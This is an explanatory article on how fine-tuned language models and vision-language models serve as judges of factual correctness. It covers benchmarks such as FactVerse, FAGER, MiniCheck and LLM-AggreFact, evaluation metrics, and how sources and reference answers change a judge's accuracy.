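# Fine-Tuned Language Models as Judges of Factual Correctness in Generated Text and Images

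## What a judge of factual correctness does

A judge is a language model that reads generated content and returns a verdict or score on it. The model or system that produced the content is called the generator. Developers build judges for many properties, such as helpfulness and safety. A judge of factual correctness evaluates whether what the text states and the images show is correct. Such a judge is often a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It is also often fine-tuned, meaning that developers trained an existing model further on labelled examples of this task.

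FactVerse is a benchmark of illustrated answers that appeared in July 2026 with a fine-tuned judge, FactJudge. Its opening example is a generated answer that explains, with pictures, how to rescue someone who is choking. Judges that score quality and coherence give it 9.5 out of 10. But the answer wrongly places the rescuer's hands on the breastbone, and the fact-focused evaluation gives it 4.6.

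The hands should be lower than the picture shows. Harvard Health's *What's new in the latest CPR guidelines?* recommends placing one fist just above the belly button, covering it with the other hand, and pulling quickly inward and upward. The chart in the American Heart Association's *Adult Foreign-Body Airway Obstruction* (2025) calls for repeated cycles of five back blows followed by five of these abdominal thrusts. It reserves chest thrusts for patients late in pregnancy and for cases where the rescuer cannot reach around the patient. A reader who copied the picture would therefore learn chest thrusts as the standard method.

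### Four questions about one answer

The scores of 9.5 and 4.6 don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The choking answer looks good and presumably matches the prompt, since the picture shows a rescue as requested, but neither criterion covers the position of the hands.

An image can match its prompt and still be factually wrong, because prompts leave most facts unstated. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a molecule of ethanol", which implies two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, though people rarely include these details in the prompt. Similarly, a prompt for the Statue of Liberty in 1890 implies a copper-brown statue, because the green patina had not yet formed. *FAGER* counts something as a fact only if a viewer can verify it from the image, using reliable sources if necessary. This excludes drawing conventions,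 such as colouring oxygen red.

They also measured how much the two questions differ. For each prompt in five datasets, they paired a factual reference image with a generated one and counted a metric as right if it scored the reference image at least as high. VQAScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, was right on only 37% to 53% of pairs, even with ties counted in its favor. Their own method, which lists the facts that the prompt implies and then checks the image against each, reached 73% to 97%. The test is a little rough because a generated image can also be accurate, and a real photograph may not show the fact in question. Even so, a metric that performs close to chance on this test is not a reliable guide to factual correctness.

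A judge may also check whether content agrees with a source, meaning the document, data or image it was supposed to respect. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for consistency with world knowledge, but notes that some researchers treat the source as the fact, so the two words mean the same thing. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) formalizes the distinction. Let D be the document and E be knowledge of the outside world. A sentence contradicts the document if D logically implies its negation. It is a fabrication if D neither implies nor contradicts it and D and E together do not support it. Some sentences fit neither definition because the document does not establish them alone but does when combined with general knowledge.

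First aid provides examples of text that is faithful to its source but not correct, and of the reverse. The American Heart Association's *New 2025 Guidelines emphasize interventions for choking, overdose and cardiac emergencies* (2025) lists alternating back blows and thrusts among that year's major changes. Suppose a generator works from an older leaflet that teaches only thrusts. Its text would be faithful but out of date if it repeated the leaflet, whereas adding back blows would make it correct but unsupported by its source.

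Truth about the world is the hardest of the four to score because the judge needs something to check answers against, usually a reference answer known to be correct. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested how reliable this check is. They had annotators look up the facts for 400 answers from EVOUNA, a question-answering dataset whose labels record agreement with a list of references. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are factually incorrect. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false.

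### Why people use judges

Careful human checking would settle most of this, but Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that it is too slow and costly for the amount of evaluation developers now do. They describe grading as a membership problem, in which the grader decides whether the generator's response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, a program can compare strings, but an answer in ordinary language can be paraphrased in too many ways to list.

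Simple matching rules can score a meaningless response above a correct one. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), which introduces an early fine-tuned judge, gives an example. The question is how many albums a band with two albums would have if it released two more. One response is "4", and the other is the unfinished phrase "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". ROUGE and BLEU, which count words and phrases shared with a reference text, give the correct answer zero because the reference is a full sentence that spells out "four". The fragment gets 0.30 on one version of ROUGE and 0.52 on BLEU. The JudgeLM model gives the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

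In a pilot by Feng and colleagues with 115 correct and 26 wrong answers, exact matching rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which requires only that the answer contain a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

A judge also works fast. The smallest version of JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight data-centre processors. A person spending one minute on each pair would need more than eighty hours. Speed matters even more when a judge must check each step of an automated system before the next step can start. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) have this use in mind in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

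### Prompting or fine-tuning, one output or two

The quickest way to get a judge is to prompt a general model with the content and instructions, perhaps including a rubric (written criteria for each score). *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the drawbacks of doing this through a company's remote service. The evaluator has to send the content to the company, and the company can change the model, after which nobody can reproduce the old scores.

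Fine-tuning a smaller model avoids both problems but takes more work. The developer collects outputs and evaluations of them from people or a stronger model, chooses a prompt format, and trains the small model to produce the same evaluations. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 training examples with scores and reasons from GPT-4. A judge trained this way also learns the mistakes in those evaluations unless someone corrects them.

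A small fine-tuned model can outperform general models on narrow tasks. Zangooei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria. They report macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance on the "yes" and "no" classes. The fine-tuned judges averaged 90.4, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash (the best general model in the comparison), 76.1 for GPT 5.6, and 74.5 for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning. On the correctness criterion, the fine-tuned judge scored 97.7 and Gemini scored 90.6. The fine-tuned judge scored lower than both Gemini and GPT on one criterion, whether a call to a software tool carries the right parameters.

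However, the comparison favours the small model, because its test items came from the same datasets as its training items. It had already learned where the line between "yes" and "no" fell in each dataset, while the general models had only an instruction. Gu and colleagues complain more broadly that fine-tuned judges often excel on their makers' own test sets but generalise poorly beyond them.

A judge can score one output at a time (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). Picking is easier. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both methods on 403 pairs, each with a good response and a matching flawed one. When judges scored the responses separately from 1 to 5, the good response scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. When they saw both responses together, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time. The benchmark concerns the use of personal information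 about a user, not factual correctness, so the figures may not carry over. The pattern is plausible for facts too, because two responses can get the same score on a coarse scale even when a judge comparing them directly could tell which is better.

Pairwise judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Zhu and colleagues found this bias in their judge and countered it by adding training examples with the answers in swapped order. A more basic limitation is that the better answer can still be factually wrong. For example, the better of two first-aid answers may have the hands in the wrong place, and somebody about to publish it needs to know that.

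### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose people have labeled eight answers correct and two wrong. One judge passes all ten, while another passes six of the correct answers and rejects both wrong ones. Both judges agree with the human labels on eight of the ten answers, but the first is useless as a check because it misses both wrong answers.

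Sensitivity is the share of correct content that the judge passes: 8/8, or 1.00, for the first judge and 6/8, or 0.75, for the second. Specificity is the share of incorrect content that it rejects: 0/2 for the first judge and 2/2 for the second. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.50 for the first judge, the same as guessing, and 0.875 for the second. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, exact matching has a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 1.00, so its balanced accuracy is 0.79.

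Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a realistic case from safety testing, with 1,000 responses of which 8.3% break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable responses, while a second catches 57% and passes 92%. Plain accuracy is higher for the second judge, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are acceptable. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first, 0.81 to 0.75. Papers differ on whether "wrong" is the positive class, and switching the labels swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves balanced accuracy unchanged. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, whereas a publisher of first-aid guides would probably accept many needless rejections to keep out one dangerous picture.

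When people give graded scores instead of a yes or no, the usual measure of agreement is rank correlation, which is how closely two scorers' orderings of the same items match. One such measure is Kendall's tau. With no ties, it is the share of all item pairs that both scorers order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. It runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order.

Suppose a judge ranks ten illustrated answers, which make 45 pairs, in the same order as people did, except that it puts their last-ranked answer, which is attractive but false, first. Nine pairs are now in the wrong order, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.60. Spearman's rho is lower, at 0.45, because it uses the squared differences between each item's two ranks and so gives more weight to one large misplacement. If the judge instead only swaps neighbours (first with second, third with fourth and so on), tau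 is 0.78 and rho is 0.94. Neither measure depends on the level of the scores, so a judge that scored every answer two points higher than people did would still have a perfect rank correlation.

### From the input to the reported number

Gu and colleagues write the process as P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the content being judged, C is the context the evaluator adds, and ⊕ joins the two into one input. The context might include the question, the rubric, and perhaps a source or reference answer. P is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The remaining steps convert these probabilities into a judgment.

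Suppose the context ends by asking whether the picture shows the hands in the right place, yes or no. An evaluator can take the word the model writes or read the probabilities of the possible words. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the raw score is the share of "Yes" between the two, 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Rescaling, which converts the score by a fixed formula, might turn it into 75 out of 100, and a cut-off at 0.5 would turn it into a pass. None of these steps ensures that answers with a score of 0.75 are right three-quarters of the time. That requires calibration, which means fitting the scores to human labels.

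The raw output need not be a number. In the grader that Feng and colleagues built, the model fills in a short form and a program looks up the score. If an answer matches no reference, the grader checks it against a note of retrieved evidence and scores it 1 if the note supports it or 0 if the note contradicts it. A false statement about what the question asked cuts the score to a quarter.

The last step is usually to average the scores of many answers, and the result depends on how the evaluator treats answers that have no score. Between 79% and 89% of the answers that the same group's earlier graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. Counting those answers as failures makes a generator look less accurate than it is, and in many cases so does leaving them out.

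## What the judge is shown: sources, reference answers and images

An evaluator can give the judge only the content to be checked, or add a source, a reference answer or a rubric. This choice limits which errors any judge model can find.

In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The generator retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. Human annotators marked this answer as contradicting its source. A judge given the answer alone found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the passages were added, the judge flagged the answer because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

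The answer would have been a good one if the passages had not mentioned cost. Call the answer y. Let w be a set of passages that leaves out the cost and w′ a set that gives a price range. The answer is right given w and wrong given w′. A judge that receives only y computes the same verdict J(y) in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A more capable model has the same problem because the two inputs are identical. (The general result is the data-processing inequality from information theory: no processing of a signal can recover information that the signal does not carry.)

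A judge can also use what its model learned in training. A model that learned first aid may recognize that the hands are on the breastbone without having a guideline in its input. But this only works for facts the model learned correctly, and it doesn't give the judge the contents of three particular passages. Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *No Free Labels*, using questions that included difficult ones from finance, such as one about the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting ownership. They found that judges grade poorly on questions they cannot answer themselves, and that references written by people bring their grades much closer to those of human graders.

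Prior knowledge can also lead a judge to reject correct answers. Kumar and colleagues asked a judge to pick out false answers in a question-answering dataset. It flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 to 0.645. They had predicted the opposite, and guess that the question leads the model to produce its own answer and mark the given one against it. This guess is untested, because the two prompts also differed in wording. The score of 0.790 without the question is also odd, since an answer alone offers little evidence except its style. It may reflect how the dataset's false answers are written more than any skill at checking facts.

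### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues at Hosho kept the model, instructions and scoring the same and varied what the judge saw. They used general models with a prompt as judges, not fine-tuned ones. One test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people labelled whether a document supports each claim.

Without the document, balanced accuracy was 0.575 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.565 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.587 for Claude Opus 4.8. Adding the document raised the three scores by about 0.2, to between 0.775 and 0.795. Gemini, the cheapest of the three, was at the top of that range. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, depending on whether one counts input or output text, but scored only 0.012 higher without the document.

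A judge that isn't shown the source often flags nearly everything. When Gemini judged sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the false ones. A comparison based only on errors caught would therefore favor Gemini without the article.

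Some other results depend on how the errors found are counted. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked the errors, the judge wrote its complaints in free text, and a small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. By this count, showing the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. A rule that only checks whether the complaint quotes the marked words gives 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge quotes so much of the answer when it lacks the source. The 1,100 claims are better evidence because each has a human label to compare with the verdict.

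The source helped in all eleven datasets behind those claims, but not everywhere else. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In translations from English, showing the judge the English sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the English drew the judge's attention towards meaning and away from other faults.

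They also wrote down 83 predictions, each with a pass mark, before the runs that would test them. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the pass mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. The record is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot check the dates. Most of the numerical predictions from their cybernetics-based theory of judging failed. The predictions that held included the gap between judges with and without the source, which doesn't depend on the theory.

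### How much of the source, and in what form

Long sources make judging more expensive. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which failed the study's criterion of no increase. When they instead removed those three sentences and kept the rest, the judge still found 87% of the errors, but false alarms nearly tripled. The judge therefore probably found much of that 87% by flagging any claim that lacked support.

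If the selection step misses the sentence that supports a claim, the judge cannot take that support into account. In these tests, extra material did less harm than missing material. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found from 92.3% to 87.3%.

When given passages that belonged to a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. The share of errors it found also rose, from 61% to 76%, but only because it flagged more text and some of the flags matched real errors. A retrieval system that fetches the wrong page can therefore make a judge appear better at finding errors.

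Format mattered somewhat. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, while the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 on summaries of long documents.

A judge that has the source need not be a large generative model. Kumar and colleagues also tested an entailment model, a small model fine-tuned to decide whether one statement follows from another. A program links claims in the answer to sentences in the source, uses the model to score support and conflict along each link, and identifies errors from the resulting graph. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method detected 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model. It also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with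 7.5. Without the links, the same entailment model comparing plain pairs of texts detected only 64% of the errors.

The graph failed on paraphrase. On 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On the 1,100 claims, it reached 0.621. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of checking, had reached 0.750 on the full benchmark, so small size was not the obstacle there, though the two figures come from different samples.

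Even with a complete source, a judge can check only whether the content agrees with that source. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes an assistant for questions about student policy, used GPT-5.4 as a judge and showed it the text that the assistant had retrieved. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's scores for agreement with that text averaged 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63. Its scores for correctness averaged 1.44, higher than the human average of 1.24.

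### When a reference answer helps and when it misleads

Many evaluators already have a reference answer for each question, and it is much shorter than the source. Kumar and colleagues tested giving the judge the reference answer instead of the source or alongside it. They used news summaries, where many different versions are acceptable, and questions with a single correct answer. The table gives balanced accuracy.

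| Added to the judge's input | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the summaries, showing the judge a correct reference written by a person was no better than showing it nothing. Adding the reference to the article removed most of the benefit of showing the article, raising the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. This is probably because two good summaries of the same article pick different facts, so the judge flags sentences that the article supports but that are missing from the reference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that even when the judge also has the article, it relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not measure this directly.

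On the single-answer questions, the judge did better with the reference answer than with the source. Part of this advantage comes from the fact that a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%). The results for both tasks held up over three runs, but they come from one judge and one dataset per task.

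Reference answers do not always make a judge less accurate on open-ended tasks. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared three judge prompts with human ratings on 48 tasks. A prompt with an expert's reference answer matched the human ratings at least as well as a plain prompt, while one that combined the reference with step-by-step reasoning did worse than both. The human raters scored each response on separate criteria, which may leave a judge less room to penalize an answer merely for differing from the reference, but the experiment didn't isolate that effect. *FinTradeBench* (2026), which covers financial questions, takes a more cautious approach to open-ended answers and has its judge check facts against the evidence, not the reference response.

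An answer can also lose marks for being more specific than the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real questions about Korean fire-safety law. The judge, GPT-4o, received the question, the fire agency's official answer and the model's answer, and returned 1 or 0. Two of the authors also graded GPT-4o's answers, with the relevant legal documents to hand. The percentages below are shares of all the graded answers.

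| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the people on 88.3% of answers, and in nearly all the disagreements it rejected an answer they had marked correct. Its sensitivity was 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity 27.1/28.0 = 0.97. It was wrong about 28% of the answers it rejected and 1.4% of those it passed. The question-answering labels that Feng and colleagues checked showed a similar imbalance.

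According to Chae and colleagues, most of the wrongly rejected answers gave more detail than a brief official answer. They also mention the opposite case, an answer that was consistent with the facts but less specific. As an example of the first kind, suppose a first-aid reference reads "give abdominal thrusts" and the answer recommends five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts. A judge shown only the reference has nothing to support the back blows, but the current guideline would support them.

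The human graders' access to the law itself matters here. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, the judge was right on 92.67% of 300 answers, but the people who labelled those answers had, by contrast, worked with the reference answer in view. This figure shows that the judge applies the reference much as people do. If a reference is wrong or too narrow, people and the judge can make the same mistake, and their agreement will still be high.

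FactJudge also uses a reference answer. The evaluation prompts in *FactVerse* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supply a "ground truth" as the answer that deserves full marks for text. For questions about people, places and objects, the judge is told to check whether the text contains all the key entities in that ground truth. This should work well for the steps of a rescue, where leaving one out is a fault. It is riskier for a request such as "introduce Alfred Nobel", because two accurate replies could share few details.

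### Reference images and fact rubrics

For images, the closest equivalent to a reference answer is a photograph of the real object. *T2I-FactualBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o a generated image and a reference image of the same concept, such as a particular handbag or breed of dog. GPT-4o scored shape, colour, texture and feature details as 0 or 1 each, and the four scores were averaged. A handbag with the right shape, colour and texture but the wrong clasp would get 0.75. If an image contained several concepts, the method averaged over them.

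A reference image can mislead in the same way as a reference summary, because it shows only one of several acceptable appearances. Two dogs of the same breed may have different coats. A modern photograph of the Statue of Liberty would lead a judge to mark the correct copper-brown as an error in a picture set in 1890. The judge has to distinguish the features that the prompt requires from those that can vary.

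FAGER, the method of Lim and colleagues, deals with this by turning the prompt and the photograph into a written rubric before any scoring begins. It uses existing models without fine-tuning them:

1. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the prompt and proposes facts that a correct image must show. It sorts them into three levels: the main subject and scene, the key parts, and fine details. For the Statue of Liberty these might be the statue itself, the raised right arm with its torch, and the seven spikes of the crown.
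2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at one or more reference images and lists only what is visible in them.
3. GPT-5.4-mini merges the two lists, with the prompt as the authority on what the image must contain. It adds missing facts that identify the subject and drops anything incidental, uncheckable or merely conventional.
4. The same model turns each remaining fact into one short question to which the right answer is "yes". It words the questions to be independent where possible, for example "Is the main object on the table?" and not "Is the apple on the table?", so that one doubt about the apple doesn't cost marks twice.
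5. Qwen3-VL-8B answers the questions from the generated image alone, with "yes" (1 point), "no" (0) or "unknown" (0.5). The score is the average.

An image that gets seven "yes" answers, two "no" and one "unknown" scores 0.75. If an image scores below 20 out of 100 on the questions about its main subject, FAGER stops there.

Unlike a single overall comparison, a rubric lets a person see which questions the image lost marks on. However, errors in earlier steps carry forward into the rubric. If the third step does not remove a false fact, correct images will fail the question based on it, and the rubric will not test any fact that was never proposed.

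The test described earlier measures how often a metric scores a true image at least as high as a generated one. FAGER did so on 73% of pairs for science, 83% for history, 82% for products, 97% for culture and 87% for a sample from *T2I-FactualBench*. FineGRAIN, an earlier method that also asks questions about the image, scored between 56% and 83%. In one failure, FAGER scored a real photograph below a generated picture because the station name "Alexanderplatz" was not legible in the photograph.

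Two features of the test probably favor FAGER. First, ties count as correct, so a metric that gave every image the same score would be counted right every time. FAGER averages a limited number of answers worth 0, 0.5 or 1, so ties are fairly likely, whereas VQAScore outputs a probability and should rarely tie. Second, Lim and colleagues take reference images for the rubric from the same benchmarks that supply the true images for the test, and they do not say that they kept the two sets separate. If the same photograph was used for both, FAGER scored it with questions that were based partly on that photograph.

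A small comparison with human ratings gives some support for FAGER. Five annotators rated the true and generated images in ten pairs from each of two datasets. FAGER agreed with their preferences on 80% of the product pairs and 90% of the culture pairs, while FineGRAIN agreed on 40% and 80%. With ten pairs per dataset, each pair changes the result by ten percentage points.

### The picture or a description of it

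FactJudge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the same vision-language model that FAGER uses, so it can process images. However, the prompts that Shan and colleagues published list the judge's input as the query, the ground truth, the generated text and a "Generated Image Description". The prompts do not specify whether this description accompanies the image or replaces it. Their formula for the image score takes the image as input, which suggests that the judge receives the image itself.

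If FactJudge read only the description, the problem in the second-floor example would arise again. One picture of a rescue might show the fists just above the belly button, and another might show them on the breastbone. The description "a rescuer stands behind the person with both arms around their torso" fits both, so a judge that reads only this sentence has to give both pictures the same score.

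A longer description might mention the hands. FactJudge's output for the published choking example mentions that they are on the sternum, so it was given either the picture or a description that included their position. But the person or model writing a description has to choose details without knowing which will matter, and the prompts involve many, including colours and patterns, the direction of arrows in a diagram, and whether the same person appears in every step. A model can also describe the picture wrongly, perhaps by recording the usual hand position for a rescue instead of the one shown. The judge would then pass a dangerous image because the position in the description was correct for a rescue.

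The full FactVerse evaluation has some protection against this, because a separate component uses questions to check the image itself. One question is whether the hands are on the abdomen, strictly below the ribcage, so the choking picture would still lose marks even if FactJudge's score did not reflect the error. To measure how much a description leaves out, one could run FactJudge on pairs of pictures that differ in a single fact, once with the pictures and once with only their descriptions.

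## Training a judge to check text against a source

A judge that has the source still has to decide whether it supports the text. Researchers usually treat this as classifying a claim as "supported" or "not supported" by a document. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) defines the checker as a function M(D, c) that equals 1 if document D supports everything in a single sentence c, and 0 otherwise.

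A claim gets the value 0 if the document contradicts it or leaves it open, even if the claim is true. With several documents, a claim passes if at least one of them supports it alone. A claim that needs support from two documents therefore fails unless someone combines the documents first.

### A claim that joins two facts wrongly

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give an example about the Moon landing. Shortened to three sentences, the document reads:

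1. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin flew on Apollo 11.
2. The mission launched on July 16, 1969.
3. They landed on the Moon four days later.

The claim is "Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969." Written out, the check goes like this:

1. The claim contains two facts: the two men landed on the Moon, and they did so on July 16.
2. Sentence 3 supports the first fact, once sentence 1 has settled who "they" are.
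3. The date in sentence 2 belongs to the launch. Sentence 3 puts the landing four days later, on July 20, so the second fact fails.
4. One failed fact is enough, and the verdict is "not supported".

Every name and date in the claim appears in the document, so a checker that relied on shared words would pass it. If we delete sentence 2 and change the date in the claim to July 20, the claim is true, but the remaining two sentences do not support it. A large model has probably seen that date many times in training, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that prompted models tend to accept this kind of correct but unsupported information.

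### Two training objectives

A classifier learns to output a probability p that the document supports the claim. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for supported and 0 for not supported. The usual objective is to minimize the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the checker gives the Apollo claim p = 0.9. The label is 0, so the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.30. If training brings p down to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.11. At test time, a cut-off, normally 0.5, turns p into a verdict.

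Other judges write their verdict as text, often with an explanation. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, trained one called FenCE. Given a claim c and a document d, it writes a critique r and a label l. Training maximizes the average of

log P(r, l | c, d)

which is the log-probability of the whole target text. Language models write in tokens (words or pieces of words), so this quantity is a sum with one term per token.

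The two objectives nearly coincide when the target is a single token. For example, the largest MiniCheck model is a text-generating model, Flan-T5, that outputs "1" or "0", and its score is the probability of "1". The objectives differ more when the judge also writes an explanation. If the critique has 60 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict supplies only one of the 61 terms in the loss, so most of the training signal concerns the wording of the critique.

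### How MiniCheck made its training pairs

Good training examples are harder to find than a good training objective. Labelling real errors is slow, and researchers had built most existing datasets for testing. Tang and colleagues therefore used two methods to generate training pairs with GPT-4.

The first method starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia and generates documents to go with them. One claim is that the Tijuana Stadium, which has room for 3,000 people, was housing more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan.

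1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, the smallest statements worth checking separately. Here these are the number of people staying at the stadium and its capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence might mention a renovation that doubled the seating, and the other an earlier capacity of 1,500.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all of these sentences but does not draw the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
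4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence left out. Without the renovation, nothing in the text gets the capacity to 3,000. Another GPT-4 check removes documents that still support the claim, which happened 53% of the time.
5. The program merges the facts into every possible shorter claim and labels each one against each document.

Two facts yield three claims (either fact alone, or both), one complete document, and up to four documents with a gap. Pairing each claim with each document gives at most 15 pairs. The document supports the claim in seven of these and doesn't in the other eight.

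One document can therefore support a claim that another, almost identical document does not. Both documents may contain the stadium's name and the figure 1,500, so word overlap helps little, and the checker has to learn to double 1,500. A simple contradiction is easier to spot. If a document reads "the renovation doubled the seating" and the claim reads "the renovation halved the seating", a model can get the label right by comparing "doubled" with "halved".

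The second method divides about 300 real news articles into three parts each, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in a sentence. The method then deletes one sentence at a time from a part, and GPT-4 labels which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. GPT-4 also checks each summary against the other two parts, where the same information may appear in different words. Tang and colleagues used these examples last in training so that the models would finish on realistic documents, and this order worked better than mixing all the data.

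Each method produced about 7,000 pairs. The researchers also made two simpler sets of the same size. GPT-4 wrote a supporting and a non-supporting document directly for one set, and inserted errors into correct summaries for the other. Models trained on the simpler sets did not learn to combine facts, and the one trained on inserted errors scored below chance on new pairs made by the first method. A model trained on pairs from either full method outperformed all the earlier checkers on pairs from the other. This supports the argument for harder pairs, although the two methods share several steps and the test pairs were also synthetic.

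Three of the researchers checked the automatic labels by labelling 80 pairs themselves and settling their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed ones 80% of the time for the first method and 78% for the second. Individual annotators matched them 85% and 88% of the time, so a lot of these cases were debatable. In one, the claim is that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document only shows that they lived there after the wedding.

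### LLM-AggreFact

Tang and colleagues combined ten existing datasets into LLM-AggreFact to test checkers on real errors. Kumar and colleagues took their 1,100 claims from this benchmark. Its maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The counts below come from *GauntletScore* (2026), in which Hobbs and Hinson ran their checker on the entire test set.

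| Dataset | What the claims are | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
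| LFQA | Sentences from long answers | 1,911 | 41% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 3,702 | 20% |
| RAGTruth | Model output based on supplied text | 16,371 | 8% |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia | 358 | 69% |

People labelled every claim in the benchmark. Some of the original datasets had a category for partially supported claims, which the benchmark counts as unsupported. Tang and colleagues wanted errors that occur naturally, so they left out datasets in which a model had been told to make errors.

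The benchmark computes balanced accuracy within each dataset and then takes the plain mean of the eleven figures. This stops RAGTruth from dominating the result, since it has more than half of the claims but only one eleventh of the weight. However, small datasets add noise. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so a different verdict on one of them moves the overall score by 100/(57 × 2 × 11), or about 0.08 points, which is enough to change the order at the top of the leaderboard.

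On the original ten datasets, the largest MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7 and GPT-4 scored 75.3. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. AlignScore, the best earlier specialized checker, scored 70.4 after training on 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck trained on 35,000 examples, including 14,000 of its own pairs and 21,000 difficult ones from an older entailment dataset called ANLI.

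Without the synthetic pairs, MiniCheck's score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The same base model trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples reached only 61.4, so more of the older data would not have made up for the missing pairs. This is the best evidence that training on the synthetic pairs helped the model detect real errors.

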